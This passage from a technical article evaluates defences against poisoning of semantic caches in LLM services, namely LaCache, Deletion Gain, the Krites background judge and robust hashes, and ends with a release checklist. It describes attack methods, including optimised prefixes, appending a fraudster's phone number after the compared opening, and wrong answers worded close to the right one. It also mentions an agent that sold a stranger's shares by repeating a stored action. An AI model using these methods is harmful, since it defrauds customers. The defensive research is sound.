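For example, let δ₂ = 0.30 and C = 0.5, so the full answers are more than 0.60 apart. Suppose the shorter answer has 60 tokens, LaCache compares the first 20, and each missing token removes at most 1% of the remaining distance. The openings are then at least 0.99⁴⁰ × 0.60 ≈ 0.40 apart, which is above δ₂. If each missing token could remove 2%, the proof would guarantee only 0.27, which is below δ₂, so LaCache would have to compare 27 tokens.

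If each of m independent checks misses an attack with probability at most p₂, together they detect it with probability at least 1 − p₂^m. If p₂ were 10%, three checks would detect at least 99.9% of attacks. However, different embedding models tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller. Using four models instead of one cut the success of the two most persistent attacks by a factor of two to four, but also reduced the share of valid matches served from 91% to 86%.

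In the main tests, LaCache reduced the share of planted harmful answers that matched the victim's question from between 79% and 95% to between 0% and 4%. With the embedding model BGE, the cache still served 90% to 93% of valid matches. With MiniLM, it served 85% to 86%, down from 95% without LaCache. In a separate test with BGE, an attack that combined false background information with an optimised prefix still matched 14% of the time, compared with 2% without the prefix.

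The proof doesn't cover a wrong answer worded almost the same as the right one, because such an answer breaks the first assumption. In Liang and colleagues' examples, the opening of "The capital of Australia is Sydney" had a similarity of 0.824 with the genuine answer, and a claim that water boils at 80 degrees Celsius at sea level scored 0.827. In that configuration, LaCache accepted any score of 0.70 or higher, so it would have served both. Raising the threshold above 0.83 would reject both, but also more than a tenth of valid matches. This gap is serious for a bank, where a harmful answer may differ from the right one by a single digit in a telephone number.

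An attacker can also get the model to give the right answer first and add the harmful content after the part that LaCache compares. This succeeded in 17.0% of attempts. Liang and colleagues reply that most of the resulting answers were implausible because the added statement contradicted the first part. This defence is weaker against fraud, because an answer can give correct instructions for cancelling a payment and then add a fraudster's telephone number without contradicting itself.

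Zhang, Yao and colleagues compared LaCache with other defences, with each defence set to reject about 5% of valid matches. The table gives the share of planted entries that delivered a poisoned answer.

| Defence | CacheAttack | Plain language | Short and disguised | Added time per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 80.2% | 30.0% | |
| Perplexity filter | 53.1% | 78.8% | 27.8% | 79 ms |
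| Salt and stricter threshold | 0.0% | 27.6% | 18.4% | Almost none |
| LaCache | 0.0% | 44.9% | 5.6% | 109 ms |
| Language model as judge | 0.0% | 23.6% | 6.4% | 4,440 ms |
| Deletion Gain and Answer Check | 1.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% | 0.02 ms |

LaCache blocked only 39.3% of the disguised entries, but this figure understates its performance, because many of the others had failed to mislead the model and contained a correct answer that should be served. Liang and colleagues also reduced LaCache's delay to 50 milliseconds, less than the table shows, by having a small model draft the opening.

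Deletion Gain protects better and runs faster in this comparison, but the researchers who made the comparison also designed Deletion Gain and the disguised attack. An operator can use both defences, since one examines the stored question and the other the stored answer. The operator would then lose the valid matches that either one rejects, which could be more than 10%.

### Checking matches in the background

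Singh and colleagues avoid the delay of a language-model judge by running it in the background. Their system, Krites, keeps one store of answers vetted by staff and another of answers from live traffic. If a question scores too low to match a vetted answer, the customer gets an answer from the live store or the language model. Meanwhile, the judge decides whether the vetted answer would have been suitable. If so, Krites saves that answer under the new wording for the next customer.

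In simulations, the share of requests served with vetted answers rose from 8.2% to 19.4% for chatbot prompts and from 2.2% to 8.6% for search queries. Total cache hits didn't change, so this improved quality but didn't reduce costs. The simulations sent every question that missed the vetted store to the judge, or about 92% of requests for the chatbot prompts. A real operator would probably judge only the closest misses and so recover fewer answers.

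Singh and colleagues argue that the extra errors can't exceed the judge's false approval rate multiplied by the share of traffic that its approvals serve. This holds only if the rate means the share of approvals that are wrong. Suppose that a judge sees 10,000 pairs, of which 500 are valid, and approves all the valid pairs and 1% of the invalid ones. Then 95 of its 595 approvals, or 16%, are wrong. If its approvals serve 11.2% of all traffic, as in the chatbot simulation, the extra errors could reach 1.8% of queries, whereas multiplying by the 1% rate would give a limit of 0.11%.

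The judge therefore needs its own test. Singh and colleagues' judge almost always agreed with people, but Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested a different judge with a different prompt. When the stored answer was included in its input, that judge rejected 30.1% of the valid matches in one collection, each in all ten votes.

Krites still serves answers from live traffic when their similarity is high enough, so it doesn't defend against poisoning. An operator could use background checks to defend against it, by keeping each new answer private to the customer who asked until a judge or staff member approves it for sharing.

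### Hashes proved safe against chosen inputs

Cryptographers have studied a more fundamental fix, which is to shorten inputs into codes that a program can use to compare them correctly even when an attacker has chosen them. *Adversarially Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions* (Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) introduced the idea. A property-preserving hash h shortens inputs x and y so that a program can decide from h(x) and h(y) alone whether x and y have some property, such as differing in fewer than t bits. The hash is robust if an attacker who knows h still can't find a pair for which the program gives the wrong result.

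Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) has no such guarantee, so an adaptive attacker can force it to miss a near neighbour. A robust hash can still make errors, because shortening an input always discards information, but it makes them too hard to find. Boyle and colleagues show that this protection must rest on an assumption that some computing problem is hard.

Their constructions only distinguish clearly close inputs from clearly distant ones. *Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions for Hamming Distance and More* (Fleischhacker and Simkin, 2020) extended the idea to an exact limit on the number of differing bits. *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions* (Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin, 2021) based a similar hash on the difficulty of standard problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). It also proved that no such hash can be much shorter than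 the one it presents.

These guarantees cover the comparison of bit strings but not the earlier step that turns a picture or text into bits, which remains as vulnerable as before. Suppose a service applies a robust hash to 256-bit PDQ codes to check whether two codes differ in at most 31 bits. The answer will be reliable, but if an attacker has altered a harmless picture so that its PDQ code is within 31 bits of a listed one, the robust hash will correctly report a match. The same is true of a scam whose embedding is close to that of the Zelle question.

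For embeddings, the right kind of hash doesn't yet seem to exist. If two embeddings a and b have length 1, the straight-line distance between them satisfies

|a − b|² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

For embeddings scaled to unit length, a cosine threshold of 0.9 is the same as a limit of about 0.45 on straight-line (Euclidean) distance. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ₁-Distance Predicates* (2025) handles a different distance, the sum of the differences between matching numbers, and only in an asymmetric form. Its guarantee covers errors in one direction, and it lists a robust hash for Euclidean distance as possible future work. It also leaves open whether someone could recover an input from its hash.

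A bank with a few thousand stored questions does not need such a hash because it can compare full embeddings exactly. The hash would most plausibly be useful in a service that would otherwise use LSH to compare long codes sent from users' own devices, where an attacker may control individual bits.

### How much evidence each action needs

No defence brings the error rate to zero, so the operator has to decide how much error is acceptable for the action the trigger sets off. A wrong suggestion wastes a few seconds of a customer's time, while a wrongful ban may cut someone off from their money or photographs.

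| Action | Evidence needed before release | Further safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a help page | A few hundred labelled inputs | An easy way to ignore the suggestion |
| Return a stored answer | An error rate within budget on real traffic, and tests with planted entries | The vetted question shown above its answer |
| Block a message | Thousands of harmless messages, and attempts to evade the filter | A clear notice and a way to appeal |
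| Place an order or move money | All of the above | A fresh decision each time and the customer's confirmation |
| Ban or report an account | All of the above, with the full list of reference examples | A person who examines the original content, and an appeal |

Showing customers the vetted question lets them notice that an answer about Zelle payments doesn't fit a question about wire transfers. Staff should write that question, because displaying another customer's words would leak them. For orders and payments, the safest rule is never to repeat a stored action. The trading agent sold a stranger's 5,000 shares by repeating one.

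Testing alone can't justify an automatic ban. Showing that fewer than 1 in 100,000 harmless uploads cause a match takes about 300,000 harmless test uploads with no matches. Even at that rate, a service with ten million harmless uploads a day would wrongly flag 100 a day. If a reviewer who saw the original pictures wrongly confirmed 2% of those matches, two innocent people a day would still lose their accounts, so the appeal matters too.

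### The acceptance checklist

The operator should fix the limits in this table before running the tests, because it is tempting to accept a bad result afterwards. For an error rate, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval should be within the limit, so that a trigger can't pass a small test by luck.

| Measure | Test set | Result that should block release |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong matches | A random sample of real traffic, plus hard pairs that differ by a negation, name, number or condition | The error rate exceeds the budget, or any type of hard pair that could cause serious harm usually matches |
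| Missed matches | Slang, misspellings, other languages and long messages that contain the request once | A block list misses more than its limit in any language that users write in |
| Share of alarms that are correct | Both error rates combined with how common real targets are | Staff can't review the expected number of alarms |
| Errors over time | Past traffic replayed in its original order | The error rate exceeds the budget in any month |
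| Forced matches | Planted entries in plain and optimised wording, made with the trigger's own embedding model | A planted entry triggers a payment or another irreversible action, or harmful answers exceed the limit |
| Resistance to adapted attacks | The same attacks, revised by someone who knows the defence and sees its scores | Success keeps rising with each round of revision |
| Leaks | Queries from an ordinary account, with response times | Replies contain similarity scores, or timing reveals what other customers asked |
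| Hidden purposes | Topics and people that a designer might target, and every new reference example | One entry attracts unexplained matches, or the released file differs from the audited one |
| Cost of the defences | Valid matches from real traffic, including polite phrases and follow-up questions | The defences reject so many matches, or take so long, that the trigger no longer pays for itself |
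| Recovery | A deliberately planted bad entry | Staff can't find the entry, remove it and identify everyone it affected |

A suggestion tool may need only the tests for wrong matches, missed matches, leaks and cost. Caches shared between customers and triggers that can block, pay or ban need all the tests. If a trigger fails a test, the operator can often still release it with a milder action, such as sending matches to a reviewer instead of closing accounts.

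A pass applies only to the combination the operator tested. After any change to the embedding model, the language model or the list of reference examples, the operator should repeat the affected tests before the new version takes any action.
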